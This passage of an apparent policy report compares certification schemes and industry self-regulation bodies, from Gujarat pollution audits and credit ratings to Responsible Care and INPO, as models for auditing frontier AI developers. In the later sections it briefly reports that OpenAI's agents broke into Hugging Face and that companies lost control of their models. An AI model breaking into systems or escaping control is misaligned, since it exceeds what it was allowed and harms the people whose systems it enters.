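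About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator penalised plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the standard, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the standard. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

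The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Plants under the new rules received the first three changes together, and the sample was too small to test each separately. The changes also depend on one another. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would have kept choosing lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors without back-checks, an auditor could have skipped the readings or taken a bribe. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still have benefited from a reputation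 for leniency.

Accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, a year after the rest of the new rules. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. Accuracy pay probably contributed to this rise, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also have caused it.

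The Gujarat results are therefore no evidence that moving the payment to a central pool would work by itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay AI assessors, which matches two of the four changes made in Gujarat.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have started to collude if it had run longer. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

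### Supply-chain auditors and who pays them

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan caught fire weeks after auditors certified it against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Hundreds of workers died, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits that violated the standard.

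*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives this example and then examines 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each. The table shows how that number varied with features of the audit.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
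| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more per audit |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included both men and women | 7% more than an all-male team |
| The most experienced auditor had served longer | More, but by less with each added year |
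| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

The study compares each factory with itself over time, so a factory's size or industry cannot explain these differences. The company's managers also said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, not by strictness.

Even so, the study is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so the researchers could not tell whether an auditor had missed violations or there were fewer to find. For instance, a factory paying for its own audit might have prepared better for it. The researchers also could not randomly assign who paid. Brands usually decided that, though managers said the decision did not depend on the factory's record. The data came from a single company, which required anonymity.

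The 8% drop, from 6.5 violations to 5.9, is small compared with what Duflo and colleagues found, though the two studies measure different things. One likely reason is that the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factory paid. A supplier could not easily choose a lenient auditor, and the auditing company knew the brand would read the report. Who chooses the assessor may therefore matter more than who pays.

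Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) also found that factories improved more after audits when auditors were highly trained, when the monitoring scheme signalled cooperation, and when the risk of exposure was greater. As in Gujarat, improvement was associated with the prospect of harm to the firm.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that disliked an agency's grade would take the securities to a more compliant agency.

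Such shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest, as a simple model shows. Suppose a bundle will lose *L* percent of its value on average. Each agency's estimate is right on average but contains an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. The bank collects several estimates and publishes only the lowest. On average, investors then see

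*published estimate = L − cσ,*

where *c* is about 0.56 with two agencies and 0.85 with three. For a simple bond with a true expected loss of 4% and errors of 0.2 points, three agencies produce an average published estimate of about 3.8%. For a complicated bundle with the same expected loss and errors of 2 points, the figure is about 2.3%. Complex assets make shopping more rewarding because honest experts disagree about them more. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many estimates the bank had withheld, but many would take the published one at face value.

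The issuer-pays model makes the problem worse. An agency that is paid only when its risk estimate is the lowest soon learns that cautious estimates lose business. It can then understate the risk, and its competitors have reason to do the same.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies cannot easily explain the pattern. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The difference in accuracy also predicted later downgrades. Neither finding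 shows how much of the failure before 2008 came from leniency and how much from honest misjudgement of unfamiliar assets.

Government approval of the agencies did not prevent any of this. Scholl argues that they had little reason to behave differently, because penalties took about a decade to arrive and were never large enough to threaten their survival. He opposes plans to license private verifiers for AI, and assumes that those verifiers would face the same incentives. That is plausible if developers could choose among several verifiers, but less so if a government assigned one.

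Even a penalty that destroys a certifier may not deter it if the penalty comes late. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees and, by Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients left. Andersen had collected consulting fees every year, and it lost its reputation only after Enron's employees and investors had been harmed.

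### Privacy seals and adverse selection

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal they could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, gave each one a new email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware.

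Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the sites that passed and 0.38% of those that failed, a ratio of about 0.45, so the seal was slight evidence that a site was untrustworthy. Most certified sites were still trustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups.

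This is adverse selection, in which a lenient certificate attracts less trustworthy applicants. A seal adds little for a site that visitors already trust but may greatly help a dubious one, and if the certifier barely checks, the dubious site can get the seal as easily as an honest one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and it certified a site owned by Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without users' consent and resisting removal.

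Edelman also found that the certified group had become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged all of them by their recent conduct. If he is right, the early members built a reputation that worse sites later used. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

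TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that the sites it passed were better than those that never applied. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for different things. TRUSTe's rules covered how sites collected and used personal data, and a site could follow them while sending hundreds of emails a week. Part of the gap may therefore be means-ends decoupling, in which sites followed the rules but the rules did not cover everything that worried visitors. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

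A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 of the 287 sites that had its privacy seal (about 1%) failing the tests. The difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the seal were estimated to be more likely to fail than others, but that difference was not significant either. A strict certifier can struggle to attract clients even when a lenient one does well. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, which made approval slow, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

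The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to broad regulation of online privacy. In November 2014, it announced a settlement with TRUSTe over allegations that the company had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 to carry out the yearly recertifications it promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014), which is less than $200 for each missed recertification. The FTC (2015) approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes.

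The settlement concerns missed checks, almost all of them after Edelman's data ended, and the FTC did not allege in its complaint that the sites involved had behaved badly, so the settlement does not confirm his result. It does show how long a certifier can skip its own procedures without its audience noticing. The FTC could act because TRUSTe's promise was precise. The company's programme rules, as the FTC quotes them, stated that participants "shall undergo recertification" every year.

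### The better record of ISO 14001

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who certify them against ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, but the results have been better. Potoski and Prakash found that certified American industrial plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The wider evidence on sustainability standards is more mixed.

To address self-selection, Potoski and Prakash controlled for each plant's earlier emissions and legal violations, and modelled its decision to seek certification. This removes differences that show up in a plant's history, but it cannot fully rule out an unrecorded cause, such as a new manager who both applied for the certificate and replaced the old equipment.

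Even if ISO 14001 certification only attracted cleaner plants and didn't make any plant cleaner, it would help an insurer find them. TRUSTe's seal instead disproportionately attracted untrustworthy sites, and the cost of qualifying is a likely reason for the difference. A company needs an environmental management system to pass an ISO 14001 audit, so one that already has a system saves most of the expense. Spence's theory requires this kind of difference in cost. At TRUSTe, an untrustworthy site could fill in the same forms as a trustworthy one.

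### Which of these conditions AI developers share

A certificate can have value even when the audited firm pays for it. This arrangement did the most harm where firms could shop for an assessor, nobody repeated the checks, and the people relying on the certificates could not see mistakes until much later. The table compares those conditions with the situation of frontier AI developers in late 2026.

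| What helped elsewhere | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the assessed firm chose the assessor, as in Gujarat | Mostly missing; developers invite their evaluators, and the White House Accord lets each company hire its own auditor |
| An independent team repeated a sample of the checks | Mostly missing; no body does this routinely |
| A bad result had consequences, as with Gujarat's dirtiest plants | Partly present; the EU can fine developers under the AI Act, but the Accord has no formal penalty |
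| The buyer wanted a strict report, as brands often did | Mixed; an insurer would, but customers may care more about features |
| Qualifying cost unsound firms more, as with ISO 14001 | Present for management-system certificates, less clear for tests of dangerous capabilities |

The position of AI assessors is more like the cases where certification failed than those where it worked. Koivula and Tlaie observed in 2025 that many assessors of AI models were small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluated. Some of their staff may come from those companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work there later.

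In a small market, an assessor with only a few possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them, but Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets also have more reputation to protect. They add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a company for a year will learn where to look, but may also come to see problems as its managers do. In the supply-chain findings, auditors who returned to a factory recorded only 4% fewer violations, but they did not work there, so the effect could be larger for embedded evaluators.

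Assessors would have a reason to be strict if their customers wanted strict assessments. Brands had reason to want them because a disaster at a supplier could damage their reputation. Scholl doubts that buyers of AI will behave the same way, since neither they nor the developers bear the full cost of an accident. An insurer would have more reason to want strict assessments if it had to pay for the damage. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 businessmen founded an association that both inspected boilers and insured them, so it would lose money if lenient inspections led to explosions.

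The Gujarat reforms depended on auditors already knowing how to measure dust and water pollution, and on a second team being able to repeat the readings with the same equipment. AI assessors often lack such established methods, but some claims about AI developers can be checked in a similar way. A second assessor could inspect the access logs again or rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, though repeating a test would not correct one that measures the wrong thing.

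## What happened where membership served as the credential

A certifier claims to have checked a firm, whereas many membership bodies ask only for a promise. The American chemical industry's main trade association first let members assess their own compliance with its code of conduct, and later made outside certification compulsory. Researchers have therefore been able to study the same association under both sets of rules.

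### Responsible Care as a code without sanctions

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. At the end of the 1980s, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes have emerged only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control.

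Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

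*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The data came from the reports on toxic releases that American factories above a certain size must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

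King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and calculated

*relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for that size and branch.*

They averaged this figure, in standardised form, across each firm's plants. A firm improved if its average fell from one year to the next.

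Firms that polluted more than was normal for their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were large and well-known firms. An insurer that took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong more often than right. TRUSTe's privacy seal had the same problem, but King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care's membership got worse over time, either because dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or because clean ones left.

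Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms had joined or left, so this check had little data. They were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up improvement. They also acknowledged that more careful emissions reporting may have made members look dirtier in 1990.

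The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised large reductions while falling behind its competitors, and only someone with data on non-members would have noticed.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It also pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Neither point contradicts what King and Lenox found about the 1990s.

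### Pollution and accidents among members

Self-selection can make a membership programme look better than it is, as it can with a certificate. It can also make the programme look worse, if firms that find pollution hard to reduce join to get help.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. For example, if political pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less. All of its plants would therefore be more likely to be in the programme, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less once their owners join for reasons like this, the programme probably caused the reduction.

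The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. In an earlier draft, which used fewer plants, some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7% to 9% and others showed no clear change. The size of the harm is therefore less certain than the lack of any benefit. The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to reduce pollution at its others.

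The same two researchers found that the programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

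Membership without outside checks may therefore have made plants safer but not cleaner, possibly because an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while routine emissions attract little attention. King and Lenox had suggested that members were protecting a shared reputation more than the environment. If so, an association of AI developers might work harder to prevent a spectacular failure than to reduce harms that outsiders rarely notice.

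### What compulsory certification added

The association voted in 2002 to require outside certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. In an article for *Quality Digest*, Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the association, gave several reasons for the change. Performance had levelled off in some areas, outsiders barely recognised the programme, and some were calling for independent oversight. The law had also caught up with the programme, and the share of Responsible Care that went beyond what regulations required fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

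Members argued intensely over the proposal. Some feared that audits would replace ethics with paperwork, and others said nobody had shown that management systems improved performance. The industry was also in a downturn, and no company wanted another audit.

The association kept considerable control over the new arrangement. Companies can choose between two specifications, and a working group of the association's members wrote one of them by adding 27 requirements to ISO 14001. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, the association sets the criteria for audit firms and deals with members that don't meet their audit obligations, while a national accreditation board oversees the auditors. Auditors visit the head office and a sample of sites, according to *RC14001 & RCMS*, a guide by the certifier DNV. Under the specification not based on ISO 14001,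 they need not return until the certificate is due for renewal after three years.

To find out whether certification reduced pollution, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

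*effect = change at member plants − change at other plants.*

Suppose emissions at the average member plant fell from 100 to 80 after 2005, and those at the average non-member plant fell from 60 to 45. Members cut 20 and non-members cut 15, so certification would get credit for a reduction of 5. Using this comparison, Vidovic and colleagues found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

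These results suggest that adding an auditor may not fix a weak club. The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted. But in Potoski and Prakash's study, plants with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than other plants did, even though those certificates also cover only a management system. Those plants had volunteered for certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed it on firms that had joined under easier rules. Responsible Care's members had also followed its codes for more than a decade by then, so they may already have made the easy improvements.

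Certification may still have helped. Companies knew from 2002 that audits were coming and could have improved before 2005, so some of the effect may fall in the earlier period of the comparison. The benefit may also have taken time to appear. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found signs that members' emissions had begun to fall faster than others' in 2009 and 2010, just as the data ended.

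The draft also left out plants that moved into or out of the programme, so it could not show whether the prospect of an audit drove away the worst members. The association's membership fell from about 180 in the late 1990s to just over 120 in 2006. Mergers may account for much of that fall, but if some companies left to avoid an audit, membership would have become better evidence of good practice even if no remaining member had changed its practices.

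The American Chemistry Council now reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) also lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, an outsider cannot tell whether members did better than the rest of the industry. Members' reductions in the 1990s had the same problem.

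### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry's self-regulation has a much better reputation. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, and by December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

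About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff on loan from other operators to each member's plant, where it watches people work and checks what it sees against INPO's criteria. INPO then grades the plant and reports the grade to the company's management, but not to the public. The chief executives meet every year and learn how one another's plants did, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. Poor grades can also raise the premiums a company pays to the operators' mutual insurer.

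Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of why this worked. It describes a transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and a surprising success for self-regulation. The hostages of the title are the plant operators, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each operator therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

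INPO also had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suspected that INPO succeeded because this threat was real, and noted two other advantages over Responsible Care: INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them.

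The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO a model for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's conclusion that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". The commission wanted any such body to supplement strong government regulation, not replace it. One option during its deliberations was to pass inspection results to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

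The evidence that INPO caused the improvement is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could with Responsible Care and the hundreds of chemical companies outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join at the same time, which makes a programme's effect hard to isolate. The operators also had other reasons to improve after Three Mile Island, including pressure from the NRC.

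Critics doubt that the regulator was as fearsome as Rees suggests. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the government watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. It also quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused the agency's majority of being hostile to its own mission. These complaints come from an advocacy group's case against the NRC and do not measure how safe the plants were. But if they are fair, INPO either had less outside help than its admirers think or achieved less than they think.

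INPO's members may well be more candid with inspectors because the grades stay private, so a plant manager has less reason to fear that a fault will be reported in the newspapers. But secrecy also makes INPO membership nearly worthless as a credential. Every operator is a member, and people who live near a plant, unlike an insurer that sees the grades, cannot find out how it was graded.

### The UN Global Compact

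The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect human rights, treat workers fairly, protect the environment and avoid corruption. It has thousands of corporate members. A company joins by committing to the Compact's principles and must publish regular progress reports. The Compact can remove companies that do not report, but nobody routinely checks whether the reports are true.

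Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the firm?*, asked whether shared norms and learning could get members to keep their commitments without monitoring and enforcement. They followed about 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010 and used several methods to account for differences between firms that joined and those that did not. Members did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members gained goodwill from belonging without making expensive changes, which is the kind of shirking club theory predicts when nobody checks compliance.

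The Compact's defenders argue that its purpose is to let companies learn from one another and discuss their conduct with critics, not to police them, so it shouldn't be judged as a regulator. There is some evidence that members are more willing to engage. Among the world's largest multinationals, members have been more likely than non-members to respond publicly to human rights allegations, though they often mention their tie to the UN even when it is irrelevant to the allegation. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) studied when buyers can treat membership as a sign that a supplier intends to be forthcoming, which is a more modest claim than that the supplier behaves well.

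This defence justifies the Compact as a forum, but not the use of its membership as a credential. In a companion article, *The United Nations global compact*, Berliner and Prakash found no across-the-board improvement beyond what members would have done anyway. They still wanted to keep the Compact, and hoped its leaders would change the rules to give members better incentives.

### The conditions behind INPO's success

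The table compares the three bodies on five conditions that might explain why INPO did better.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | UN Global Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Yes for accidents, less for routine pollution | Hardly |
| Few members | Yes | Between 130 and 160 chemical producers | No, thousands |
| Members inspect one another | Yes | Only through a voluntary review added in 1996 | No |
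| Credible sanctions | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association never used | Removal for failing to report |
| A public regulator behind the club | Yes, with power to close a plant | Regulators enforced the law, but not the codes | No |

INPO had all five, so its record cannot show which mattered most or whether four would have been enough. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives a shorter list. He argues that effective programmes discipline members through outside pressure, evaluate them clearly and impartially, and give them a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care had the forum from the beginning and gained outside auditors later, but never had a regulator that enforced its codes.

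### Whether AI developers are hostages of one another

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, applied the nuclear argument to AI in 2026. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in Live Science, he argues that the largest AI companies are also hostages of one another, because one large disaster could tarnish the whole industry. He cites incidents in which companies lost control of their models. He recommends that developers evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information and let independent auditors check compliance, with the state as a background enforcer.

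AI developers plausibly share this danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI alone, but five other companies signed the White House Accord with it. However, AI developers compete for customers in a way nuclear operators did not. When an accident closed one utility's reactor, its customers could seldom switch to another utility. If Larkfield's model caused a scandal, many of its customers could move to a competitor within days, so competitors might gain from a small failure and suffer only from a very large one.

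Bhardwaj also uses "hostages" to describe a second problem, in which one reckless company may push the others to follow. A developer that fears losing the race has a reason to become less careful, whereas fear of another Three Mile Island gave nuclear operators a reason to make each other more careful. Club membership would help with this second problem only if the club could hold every serious competitor to the same rules.

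Frontier developers are few enough to watch one another closely. But INPO covers every company that runs an American reactor, while important AI developers, including xAI, do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. American AI developers also compete directly with foreign ones, whereas American reactor operators do not. Members might resist a costly rule if it left companies outside the forum free to take their customers.

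AI developers largely do not inspect one another, although Elon Musk has suggested peer review before companies release advanced models, according to Live Science. Visits by competitors would be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry. An electric utility loses little by letting a visiting engineer watch its control room, but a developer's training methods may be its most valuable secret. Evaluating only the finished model would better protect those methods but reveal little about the company that built it. Inspectors who don't work for a competitor could examine the company itself.

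The Forum's sanctions are also weaker, since it publishes no grounds for expulsion. INPO's link to insurance may be easier to copy. An insurer that saw inspection results could charge a careless developer more, but this would put pressure only on developers that need insurance, and a very rich company might choose to bear the risk itself.

Bhardwaj accepts that the analogy has limits, because nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights. He also believes private coordination works only alongside transparency, verification and public authority. For AI developers, public authority is the weakest of these, at least in the United States, where no agency licenses frontier models. An INPO inspector who finds a dangerous plant can ultimately turn to an agency that can close it, but a peer inspector who found a comparable danger at Larkfield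 could do little more than tell the other members.

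## Which credential is harder for developers to capture

A peer inspector at Larkfield would work for a competitor, and a certifier would probably work for Larkfield itself. Either might go easy on it, so it matters how many separate safeguards developers would have to get round in each case. The argument that certification resists capture better has five premises:

- The developers do not write the standard.
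- They neither choose nor pay the assessor.
- The assessor can get evidence without their goodwill.
- The assessor can publish its findings, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate.
- Somebody polices the assessor.

If all five premises hold, Larkfield can get an undeserved certificate only by winning over one outsider and escaping the notice of another. In a membership body, Larkfield and its competitors often write the rules, sit on the board and decide whom to expel, so they already hold most of the powers they would need to capture it. But the premises describe an ideal certification scheme, and one weak point can be enough to make a scheme easy to capture. For example, a strict standard gives little protection if Larkfield can choose an assessor that ignores it.

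### Who writes the standard

Members of an industry body usually write its criteria and can rewrite any that become inconvenient. Companies also contribute to ISO standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but no single applicant can rewrite a standard before being audited against it.

Nobody has written a comparable text for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues found no set of auditing criteria that was both generally accepted and detailed enough. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, have even less guidance. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the first such partnership in September, acknowledged that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI made a similar point in November, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new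 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Developers and evaluators therefore settle the scope by contract. METR, for example, will examine how OpenAI's models behave in training. It will set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If the worst problem arose in a smaller run, METR could miss it even if its work were faultless.

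Developers can supply the expertise a standard needs without having the deciding vote. A harder problem is that many of the experts are not fully independent. Brundage and colleagues note that many specialists in frontier AI hold shares in the companies, so even a committee with no developers on it could favour those companies.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

This premise fails for most certificates, because the applicant usually hires the certifier. The threat to the certifier's independence grows with the share of its income that comes from one client. Suppose a certifier's only clients are four developers, and each pays it $1 million a year, or 25% of its fees. If it lost one of them over an honest report, it might have to dismiss a quarter of its staff. Brundage and colleagues report that in other audit fields, independence is typically considered threatened once a client provides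 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

There are too few frontier developers for an assessor to solve this problem by finding more clients. Six clients paying equal amounts would still each provide about 17% of its fees. If the assessor kept its four clients, it would need 40% of its fees to come from other work to bring each client's share down to 15%, and 60% to bring it down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or assessors with other lines of business. A higher limit would be easier to meet, but it would allow more of the dependence that the limit is meant to prevent.

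Other business from the same client can create its own conflict of interest. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Accenture is so large that one client's evaluation fees would probably matter little to it, but it also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture despite thinking that pooled or government funding would be better.

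METR relies on other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. In a report quoted by NPR, METR said that AI companies give it access to unreleased models and some free computing power, but that it otherwise takes no payment from them or their employees. On those terms, OpenAI would have paid no fee for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. METR acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies. If Anthropic turned METR's evaluators away, METR would still lose the access that makes its findings valuable.

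One advantage of a membership body over a certifier that each developer hires separately is that no single developer controls the inspectors' funding. If six members each pay a sixth of the budget, a member that dislikes an inspection can withhold only its own share. This protection disappears if all six want lenient inspections, since together they control both the money and the board.

Whoever pays an assessor has interests. Donors can lose patience, and a government may want its country's developers to look good. But the payer does not have to be neutral if a false result would hurt it, as it would an insurer. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention for this reason, though they found little evidence on how such arrangements perform. The reasoning applies less to donors, because a foundation loses little money if one report is too favorable.

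### Evidence that depends on goodwill

Unlike government inspectors, who can often demand records, AI evaluators have to ask for them. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but they had no power to compel it.

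Evaluators are aware of this weakness. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies can almost dictate terms.

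An industry body's staff are usually no better placed than certification auditors to check a developer's safety practices, since they see only what members agree to show them. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations entered every American nuclear plant, but they had the backing of a public regulator. The Frontier Model Forum has not published any rule giving it the right to inspect its members.

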